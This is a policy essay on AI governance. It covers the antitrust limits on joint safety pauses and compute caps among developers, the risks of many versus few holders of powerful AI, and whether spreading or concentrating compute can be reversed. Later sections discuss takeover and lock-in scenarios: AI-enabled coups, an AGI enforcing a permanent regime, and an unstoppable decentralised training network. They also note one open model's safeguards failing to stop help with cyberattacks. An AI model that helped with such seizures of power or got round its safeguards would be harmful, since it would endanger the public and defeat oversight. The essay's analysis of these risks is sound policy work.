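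In 2014 the two agencies said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about threats, such as the signatures of an attack or ways to block it. The same reasoning easily covers information about flaws in AI models, but not about prices, output or business plans, so it gives little reassurance to companies that want to discuss how fast to develop AI. A year later Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat information, which a commentary in Lawfare suggests as a model for a law on AI safety.

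### From sharing a warning to capping compute

Under these rules, the legal risk depends on how much of its independence each developer gives up.

| Agreement | Likely legal test | Risk | What the developers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a newly found vulnerability | Rule of reason | Low | Very little |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Some freedom over how they test |
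| Agree on a release date | Possibly condemned outright | High | The chance to release first |
| Cap training compute | Possibly condemned outright | High | The chance to train a larger model |

A developer that warns its rivals about a flaw leaves each of them to decide how to respond. The warning should not include the developer's launch plans.

A common test is riskier because rivals can design it to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with their own recruits and voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which they claimed was unsafe. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that such conduct could make them liable under antitrust law. AI developers would be in a stronger legal position if outsiders wrote the test, smaller companies could take part, and each developer decided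 for itself how to respond to a failure. If they all promised to withhold any model that failed, the test would start to work like a limit on output.

The simplest case is an agreement on a release date. If two developers promise each other not to release a new model before March, customers can't get a better model from either of them until then, and neither developer has to fear that the other will release first.

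Developers that agreed to cap training compute could still compete on price, algorithms and release dates, so they could argue that courts should judge the agreement under the rule of reason. But the cap would restrict their most important input, and it would affect suppliers as well as customers. The five leading developers use so much of the world's AI compute that chipmakers and cloud companies might lose sales, and sue, if the five agreed to use less.

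Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that combines several of these elements. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been dealt with. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a serious risk if they sign a formal agreement. It is easier to defend an intermediate version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

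Firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

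### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September 2026 essay on pacing, writing that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. But he also suggested coordination that went beyond conversations, which Holland & Knight lists as limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

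Senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described companies approaching both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

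Within days of Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," stressing that this was his personal opinion. Regulation can keep newcomers out by making it expensive to enter a market, and an exemption lets the companies already there stop competing with one another, so together they would protect the leading developers from nearly all competition.

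Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere's own interests are mixed. A slowdown that bound only the largest companies would help it catch up, so it has more reason to worry about rules written by such a group than about the slowdown itself.

Other critics said that developers didn't need an exemption:

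- Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for a waiver for his company, Google and Anthropic to talk about safety.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.
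- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

These answers are convincing for safety talks and for sharing information about threats, but they don't show that rivals could lawfully agree on a release date or a compute cap. Khan's point is about holding each company responsible for its own products, which is a different way of making AI safer. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

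Senator Josh Hawley rejected an exemption too, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would make companies liable for harm done by AI agents that they design recklessly. Liability gives each developer a reason to be careful without an agreement with its rivals. But a company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns, so liability is weakest against the catastrophes that a joint slowdown is meant to prevent.

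In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies should get special protection if they agreed to slow down or coordinate new releases. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert preferred regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to avoid the risks themselves. Another objected to letting officials trade lost competition against safety, since they could then do the same for every other social goal. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber published selected comments without a count, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

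The agencies have been slow to issue guidance. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. In March, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted clearer guidance, Eichelberger (2026) reports in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*. A month later he warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September the department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety, but the agencies don't appear to have issued any by the end of November.

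### Why a small number of rivals is suspect

A small group of rivals can reach and police an agreement more easily than a large one, which is also why antitrust authorities worry about concentrated markets. An inspector who confirms that five companies have stopped training also confirms that none of them is about to outcompete the others with a better model.

A similar problem is that the more of the industry an agreement covers, the more it could slow AI and the more it could harm customers. A pact between two minor developers would do little to slow AI, and customers could still buy from somebody else. If all the leading developers joined, the pact could slow AI considerably, but customers would have nowhere else to go.

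Under the withdrawn guidelines, the agencies normally left a research collaboration alone if at least three independent research efforts outside it could compete with it. Only two of five comparable developers could have worked together under that rule, compared with 47 of 50. The talks among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have left only Meta and SpaceXAI outside, unless the agencies also counted Chinese laboratories or smaller developers. The rule never protected agreements that courts condemn outright, so a bare promise to pause wouldn't have qualified regardless of the number of developers.

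Breaking up the largest companies would make a joint slowdown look less like a cartel, but it could also make one harder to arrange. An agreement that outsiders can't see is harder to trust and looks more like collusion.

### What public supervision would change

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but favour structured safety talks between rivals as a stopgap until Washington provides "real leadership". The Mondaq briefing advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and consider whether they are excluding anyone. A public official could enforce these limits by setting the agenda, attending the meetings and keeping a record. Smaller developers could also attend, which would answer part of Gomez's complaint.

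An official's presence wouldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, then argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that tacit approval gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House accord doesn't exempt the companies' meetings under it from antitrust law either. Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence while his agency investigates several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

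Felstead argues that a law ordering developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's federal affairs lead said that Amodei's pacing ideas were too new for the company to know whether or how to turn them into legislation, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

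A government order to slow down would weaken one argument for concentration, because developers wouldn't have to trust or bargain with one another and their number would matter less. Supporters of concentration could still argue that five developers are easier to inspect than fifty, and that a government is more likely to impose a limit if the main companies accept it.

Antimonopoly critics would have less reason to fear collusion, because officials would set the limits. They could still object that the rules protected the largest companies. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026, but half the revenue of a company bringing in $100 million. The Frontier Act would reduce this burden by basing its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. Open-source advocates who distrust central authority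 would worry that an official with the power to suspend dangerous projects could also use it against a political opponent's project.

Congress hasn't passed either kind of law. Members of the incoming Democratic majority have promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it isn't yet clear what form their work on AI will take.

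## Whether many holders of powerful AI would restrain one another

If neither a law nor an agreement stops a reckless developer, other people with powerful AI might. Open-source advocates assume this when they argue that rivals check one another. But every new holder could also cause a catastrophe, so spreading powerful AI makes the world safer only if the holders prevent more harm than they cause.

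### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each of n independent holders has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5% for five holders and 63% for a hundred. For a hundred to be as safe as five, each holder's risk would have to fall to 0.05%. Mutual checks would therefore have to prevent 19 of every 20 catastrophes that the holders would otherwise cause.

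The 63% estimate is too high if most of the hundred holders have too little compute to do much damage, or if their failures coincide. If all of them ran the same model with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail in the same year, and the yearly risk would stay close to 1%. But then no safe system would be left to stop the failed ones.

The figure is too low if competition makes everyone less careful, or if a few holders are much more dangerous than the rest. If 99 holders each had a 0.5% risk and one had a 50.5% risk, the average would still be 1%, but the combined risk would be 70%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the effect of spreading AI depends on the threat. The worst system matters most if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, but the average matters more if well-behaved systems can work together to contain a bad one.

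In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but a few would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Threats of retaliation wouldn't stop those who didn't mind dying, even though everyone else had a bomb too. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

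He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

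Bostrom argues that modestly limiting the number of dangerous people would achieve little. Nobody knows whether it would take a thousand attackers to devastate civilisation or only one, so halving the number of dangerous people might reduce the risk by just 5–10%. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who have a very dangerous AI system would help much less than restricting the system to a handful of people.

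Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says little about the dangers of the intensive surveillance and global governance that he thinks a vulnerable world would need. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too much on governance.

Well-meaning holders can do harm too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind, because one developer can make them available to everyone.

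Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 20% chance of misjudging this. With one developer, the chance of a release is 20%. With five developers who decide separately, it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the five took a majority vote, it would be 6%.

Acting independently works better when the release would do good. If each of the five had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all five would reject it only 0.03% of the time, while a majority vote would block it 6% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their case against acting alone. But history is a weaker guide to steps that could end civilisation, since humanity has survived all its mistakes so far.

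### When attackers benefit first

Whether holders can stop one another depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance can change as both sides invest more. In one of their models, a computer system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, while the defender independently finds and fixes D:

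flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and it reaches zero once the defender finds them all. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but it later helps the defender, because few flaws are left that the defender hasn't found.

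The pattern appears where a defender can protect every point of attack and wins at any point it fully protects. Missile defence probably doesn't fit, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If the attacker and defender both fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many of the attacker's get through.

Spreading capable AI would increase effort on both sides, so computer networks could become less safe for some years before they became safer. The model also has only one attacker. If defenders found 90 of the 100 flaws and ten independent attackers found 50 each, the attackers together would know almost all of the ten flaws the defenders missed. But attackers and defenders who use the same open AI model may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

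### Cybersecurity

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its weaknesses. He adds that companies dealing with recent security incidents, including Hugging Face, used open models to patch vulnerabilities. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises a similar argument about software by the legal scholar Peter Swire. Flaws in code are hard to keep secret, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them, so disclosure helps software developers much more than it would help an army to publish the location of its land mines.

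An open AI model differs from open-source software because it can find flaws in other people's programs. This makes those programs safer only if their owners fix the flaws before somebody exploits them.

Network owners get some time to prepare because the best closed models are ahead of open ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that they were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Running DeepSeek V4-Pro through one long simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests are weak evidence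 about attacks on well-protected networks.

The gap may widen again, since AISI's estimate doesn't show whether open models can match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat other open models but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

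Even seven months may be too short for organisations that are slow to install security patches. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. If organisations patched half of their remaining vulnerable machines every two months, 25% would still be exposed after four months and 9% after seven.

Faster defence can make up for a large number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get past several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that the relative speed of the two sides matters more than the number of attacks. For example, if an intruder faces ten defences and has an even chance of getting past each one undetected, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If defenders become twice as fast, they catch two-thirds of intruders at each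 stage and only one attack in 59,000 succeeds, which would offset a 58-fold increase in attacks. If attackers become twice as fast instead, one attack in 58 succeeds.

A large bank can use AI to repair its systems within days, but a small hospital may have nobody to do the work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that greater investment favours defenders only if organisations make that investment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it would be very useful to decide which side has the advantage overall, since the goal is to strengthen defence either way. Open models are likely to help organisations that can quickly fix the flaws these models find, and to leave those that can't more exposed to attack.

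### Biology

Defence is probably slower in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, but testing a vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people takes much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. If infections double every week, one case becomes about 16,000 after 14 weeks and 268 million after 28. A pathogen also copies itself, so an attacker would need no further compute after releasing it.

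AI can already help with parts of making a biological weapon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, though making a weapon takes more than good instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Their pattern probably doesn't apply, because a defender can't prepare a separate treatment for every pathogen that somebody might design. Broader measures, such as cleaner indoor air, might come closer to protecting against all of them.

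Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. That is reassuring about ordinary criminals but not about people who want to kill on a mass scale. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological and nuclear weapons.

Zuckerberg wants governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful substances, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Both measures would make spreading AI less dangerous by tightly controlling what people need to turn a design into a weapon.

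### Politics

If the strongest holder of powerful AI tried to become a dictator, the others could unite against it or join it in return for a share of its power. States have done both. Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, then went to war against him in 1813, after the invasion had failed and he looked beatable. A leader whose AI systems were improving quickly might never look that weak to its rivals.

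Resistance is harder to organise when there are many holders. Suppose each holder would gain 100 if the dominator were stopped and would lose 5 by joining the resistance. If there are five holders and each one who joins adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, the expected gain from joining is 20, so everyone has a reason to join. If there are a hundred holders and each adds one point, the expected gain is only 1, so every holder would rather leave it to the others.

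A takeover is also harder to arrange when there are many rivals. An actor with 30% of the world's compute would need the support of two rivals to control a majority if the rest were split equally among four, but 29 if it were split equally among a hundred. It would struggle to approach that many in secret. The rivals might not be independent, however. If they all operated in one country, its government could order them to cooperate, and in some of the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues fear, the head of government seizes power.

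### Defenders with more compute

Advocates such as Zuckerberg reply that defenders will have more compute than attackers, and sometimes better models. This could work well for software. If attackers found 9 of a system's 100 flaws and defenders found and fixed 90, attackers would have about one flaw left to use, compared with eight if defenders also found only 9. This advantage would be less reliable in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed.

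This argument relies on unequal compute. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wants society to keep defenders always stronger and better equipped than the people they guard against. He would also have developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials could repair critical systems early. But if police, armies and cloud companies had far more compute than criminals, they would also have far more than ordinary citizens, whose own AI could do little to check them. Citizens would have to rely on courts, elections and rivalry among the defenders, much as they do now.

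### One holder, a few or many

A few comparable powers might avoid both the tyranny of one and the accidents of many. Suppose that each holder again has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The strongest also has a 10% chance of trying to dominate everyone else, and each of the others independently has a 50% chance of stopping it. These invented numbers give the following yearly risks:

| Holders | Domination | Catastrophe | Sum |
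|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 63% | 63% |

The combined risk of domination and catastrophe is lowest with four holders. Each new holder adds nearly the same risk of catastrophe, while the first few rivals provide most of the protection against domination. If the risk of catastrophe were only 0.1% per holder, the best number would still be only seven. But if each rival had only a 5% chance of stopping the strongest, a single holder would be safest, because extra holders would add more danger than protection. Adding the two risks treats domination and catastrophe as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

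The Cold War suggests that mutual restraint also depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union became more stable in the mid-1960s, when each had weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike. Bostrom argues that if a first strike could have destroyed those weapons, fear alone might have pushed either side into attacking.

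Holders of powerful AI may have no deterrent as secure as a nuclear-armed submarine. Large data centres are easy to find, and a rival might sabotage them. A rival might also use recursive self-improvement to gain a decisive lead. An attacker couldn't easily destroy or seize compute spread across thousands of sites, although inspectors would also find it harder to monitor.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal can then keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily and any wars they fight are large. A balance among a few AI powers would therefore be most stable where defence is easy, which is also where letting many people have powerful AI would be least dangerous.

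## Which is easier to undo, spreading compute or concentrating it

Nobody can be sure whether many holders of powerful AI would restrain one another. Because a government might choose wrongly, it has reason to prefer the policy that is easier to reverse. Supporters of spreading compute and supporters of concentrating it both claim that this argument favours their side.

Supporters of concentration say that if AI spread too widely, nobody could reverse it. A government that keeps compute in a few hands can later sell chips, rent them out or order companies to publish their models, but once thousands of people own chips and models, it can't easily take them back. Kryś and colleagues describe an extreme case, a peer-to-peer network whose machines coordinate directly with one another. If somebody switches one off, the others reorganise and carry on, so the network has no off switch. No training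 network is fully decentralised yet, though Prime Intellect has made it a goal. Supporters of concentration therefore argue that society should concentrate compute first and spread it later, once people know how dangerous AI is.

Advocates of dispersal reply that there may be no chance to spread compute later. Those who hold concentrated power could use it to stop anyone from taking it away, so they would have to agree to give it up. The advocates conclude that society should spread compute while courts, legislatures and rivals can still insist on it.

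### The value of keeping options open

Economists call the benefit of not closing off a choice too early "quasi-option value". In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows what preserving it would be worth. Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland is worth 120, while preserving it is worth 200 if it contains valuable species and 20 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, so preserving it is worth 110 on average, and a simple comparison favours clearing it.

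Now suppose that a year's study would reveal the forest's value, at a cost of 10 in lost crops. The owner would then preserve a valuable forest (200) and clear the other kind (110), for an average of 155. Waiting is worth more than the best immediate choice, and the difference is the quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = value of waiting − value of the best choice now = 155 − 120 = 35

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delaying a decision has quasi-option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting brings new information.

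The principle favours whichever choice leaves the other one open, so it gives no clear answer if both may be permanent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through such a case. A government can spend $2 billion on stopping a pollutant now, or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. It can't recover the money once spent, and pollution that builds up while it waits lasts for decades. The better choice depends on how quickly the pollutant disappears. Waiting is better by $87 million if 2% disappears each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1% does.

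With compute, it isn't clear which policy counts as waiting. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has been rising, while developers have kept publishing stronger open models. If governments do nothing, chip ownership may become even more concentrated, and dangerous AI capabilities may spread too.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that a permanent mistake costs 100 and a mistake that society later corrects costs 10. Then

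expected loss = chance of a mistake × (100 × chance it is permanent + 10 × chance it is not)

| Choice | Chance of a mistake | Chance it is permanent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread compute | 20% | 90% | 18.2 |
| Concentrate it, with strong courts and rivals | 20% | 30% | 7.4 |
| Concentrate it, with weak courts and rivals | 40% | 60% | 25.6 |

Ease of reversal is only part of the comparison. When courts and rivals are weak, spreading compute is better even though it is harder to undo, because it is less likely to be a mistake.

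The table also treats all permanent mistakes as equally bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts human extinction in the same category as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, since humanity couldn't recover from either. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse, and that reckless developers are its most likely cause, would assign a larger loss to spreading compute.

Learning that a policy has failed helps only if somebody can do something about it. If compute has been concentrated, the people who could change course would be the ones with the most to lose from doing so. If it has been spread widely, nobody could stop all the people who have it, even if everyone saw the danger.

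### How long chips last

A programme to spread compute may put chips, published models, skills and factories into new hands. Chips are the least durable of these.

Estimates of a chip's life vary because people measure different things. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought a chip could train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more. Hyperscalers depreciate their chips over roughly five or six years, though an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks the chips stop earning enough to justify their cost much sooner. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

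Chips also fail. A Meta study cited in an AFP report in SpaceDaily found an annual failure rate of 9%, which would leave 62% of chips working after five years. An analyst quoted in the same report says chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years.

Other evidence suggests that chips stay useful for longer. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. Google says it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. The 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 also suggests that older chips don't quickly become worthless, at least during a shortage.

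For the balance of power, a holder's share of the world's compute matters more than the age of its chips:

share after t years = initial share × (w ÷ g)ᵗ

Here g is the yearly growth factor of the world's stock and w is the fraction of the holder's chips that survive each year. If the stock keeps tripling each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, and no chips fail, a holder that starts with 9% of it and buys no more chips has 3% after one year and 1% after two. If 9% of the holder's chips fail each year, its share after two years is about 0.8%. If the stock grows only 2.6-fold a year and no chips fail, the holder's share falls to about 1.3% after two years.

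However, old chips don't become less capable in absolute terms. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would now take about four months to train a model like GPT-5. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then two years from now the same cluster could do it in about two weeks. A government that spread chips once and then stopped would soon lose most of the benefit, because the new holders would be too small to balance the leaders, but much of the danger would remain.

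### Factories, models and skills

A country with its own chip factories can keep its share of the world's chips from shrinking. If the world's stock triples every year, two-thirds of the chips at the end of each year are new. A country that started with no chips, but made and kept 5% of each year's new ones, would hold 3.3% of the stock after one year and 4.4% after two, and its share would approach 5%. Factories take years to build and can run for decades, so a country that has them is much harder to cut off than one that imports its chips.

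By the same arithmetic, if the hyperscalers received only about 40% of one year's new chips, their share of the total stock would fall from 71% to 50% without any chips being confiscated. In this narrow sense, both spreading and concentrating chips are easy to reverse while the stock is growing so fast. If growth slowed, today's distribution would take much longer to change.

Published weights are harder to take back, because they are easy to copy and nobody knows who has a copy. Kryś and colleagues note that authorities can still intervene at the big data centres people need to run a large model at scale. But that does little to stop someone who needs only one copy for help making a weapon. The skills people gain by training models also last, and people can take them abroad or teach them to others.

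Governments have sometimes recovered weapons after they spread. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996, five years after the Soviet Union broke up. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns within eighteen months of a massacre in 1996. A buyback could also work for chips. At the analyst's rate of decline, $5 billion worth of chips, enough for 1% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, would be worth $500–750 million within four years. But the most dangerous owners would be the least likely to sell, and a buyback could not recover the models.

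### How long monopolies last

Governments have also undone concentrations of economic power, though slowly. The table shows three US cases.

| Company | Government sued | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911 | About 5 years |
| AT&T | 1974 | The company gave up its local telephone networks in 1984 | About 9 years |
| IBM | 1969 | The government dropped the case in 1982 | 13 years |

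The lawsuits began long after the companies had become dominant. Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil by around 1880, three decades before its break-up in 1911. Competition had already reduced its share considerably by then, and IBM faced new rivals in small computers by the time its case ended. Competition can weaken a monopoly without a court order, but that also takes years. AI took nine years to go from the transformer paper in 2017 to models that help build their successors.

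These cases are reassuring only about companies that remain weaker than the state. Standard Oil had no way to stop the government from enforcing the Supreme Court's order. A political monopoly controls the police and courts itself and can last much longer, as the Soviet Communist Party did when it held power for 74 years.

AI companies have advantages that would outlast their present chips. Long contracts reserve future capacity, so a government that redirected new chips would have to cancel those contracts or compensate the parties. Revenue from today's models pays for the next generation of hardware. Officials may hesitate to break up a company whose systems run government departments or weapons. A determined legislature could overcome these obstacles with laws, taxes and public alternatives if it could still enforce its decisions.

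A lead in self-improving AI could threaten that ability. Suppose a follower is always one year behind a leader. If both triple their capability each year, the leader is always three times as capable. But if growth accelerates, from 3-fold in the first year to 9-fold in the second and 81-fold in the third, the leader ends the third year 81 times as capable, even though the follower is still only a year behind. A government might have a year or two to act against such a developer, rather than the decade it would have had to act against AT&T.

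### When power becomes permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether advanced AI could make a society's institutions last indefinitely. They consider a feature of society locked in when its long-run outcome was once uncertain but only a few outcomes are now likely. The feature may still change within that range.

Philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises how this could happen. A dominant government trains an AGI to enforce a particular constitution and gives it authority over the military and police. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. This regime could always consult the original AGI, whereas human regimes eventually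 lose their founders and disagree about what those founders wanted.

MacAskill adds that a regime needn't plan for permanent rule at the start. If its leaders could secure power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It is a serious problem for the plan to concentrate compute first and spread it later, because the arrangement could become impossible to undo while it still looked temporary.

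Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that an earlier version of the argument depends on one power suddenly taking over through rapid AI self-improvement, which he doubts will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that lock-in is possible, calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Their doubts weigh most against claims that a regime could last millions of years, but a choice about compute would be hard to undo even if the regime lasted only fifty years.

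Lock-in can also happen without a single ruler. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems enforce on both parties, and a world where defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can take anything from anyone else. The distribution of power at the start of such a world could last indefinitely. This gives advocates of dispersal another reason to act early, but a badly designed dispersal could also become permanent.

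### Dispersal that a government could reverse

The simplest way to spread compute and still be able to stop is to set a time limit. A public agency could lease chips to many holders for three years, with a third of the leases ending each year. If it stopped renewing them, the programme would end within three years, and no more than a third of the holders would lose their chips in any one year.

A holder that needs the agency to renew its lease can't easily resist the agency, much as Anthropic would struggle to defy all its cloud providers. Fixed-term leases that nobody can cancel early would give holders some independence. But if the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, a holder's chips would fall to 1/27 of their original share of that stock by the end of a three-year lease, so the holder would depend on the agency mainly for new chips.

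Governments could also rely on that decay and threaten to stop selling new chips to holders that broke safety rules. The threat would work slowly against a holder that already had a dangerous model. Like export controls, it would encourage countries to build their own chip factories, which would make the spread of compute harder to reverse.

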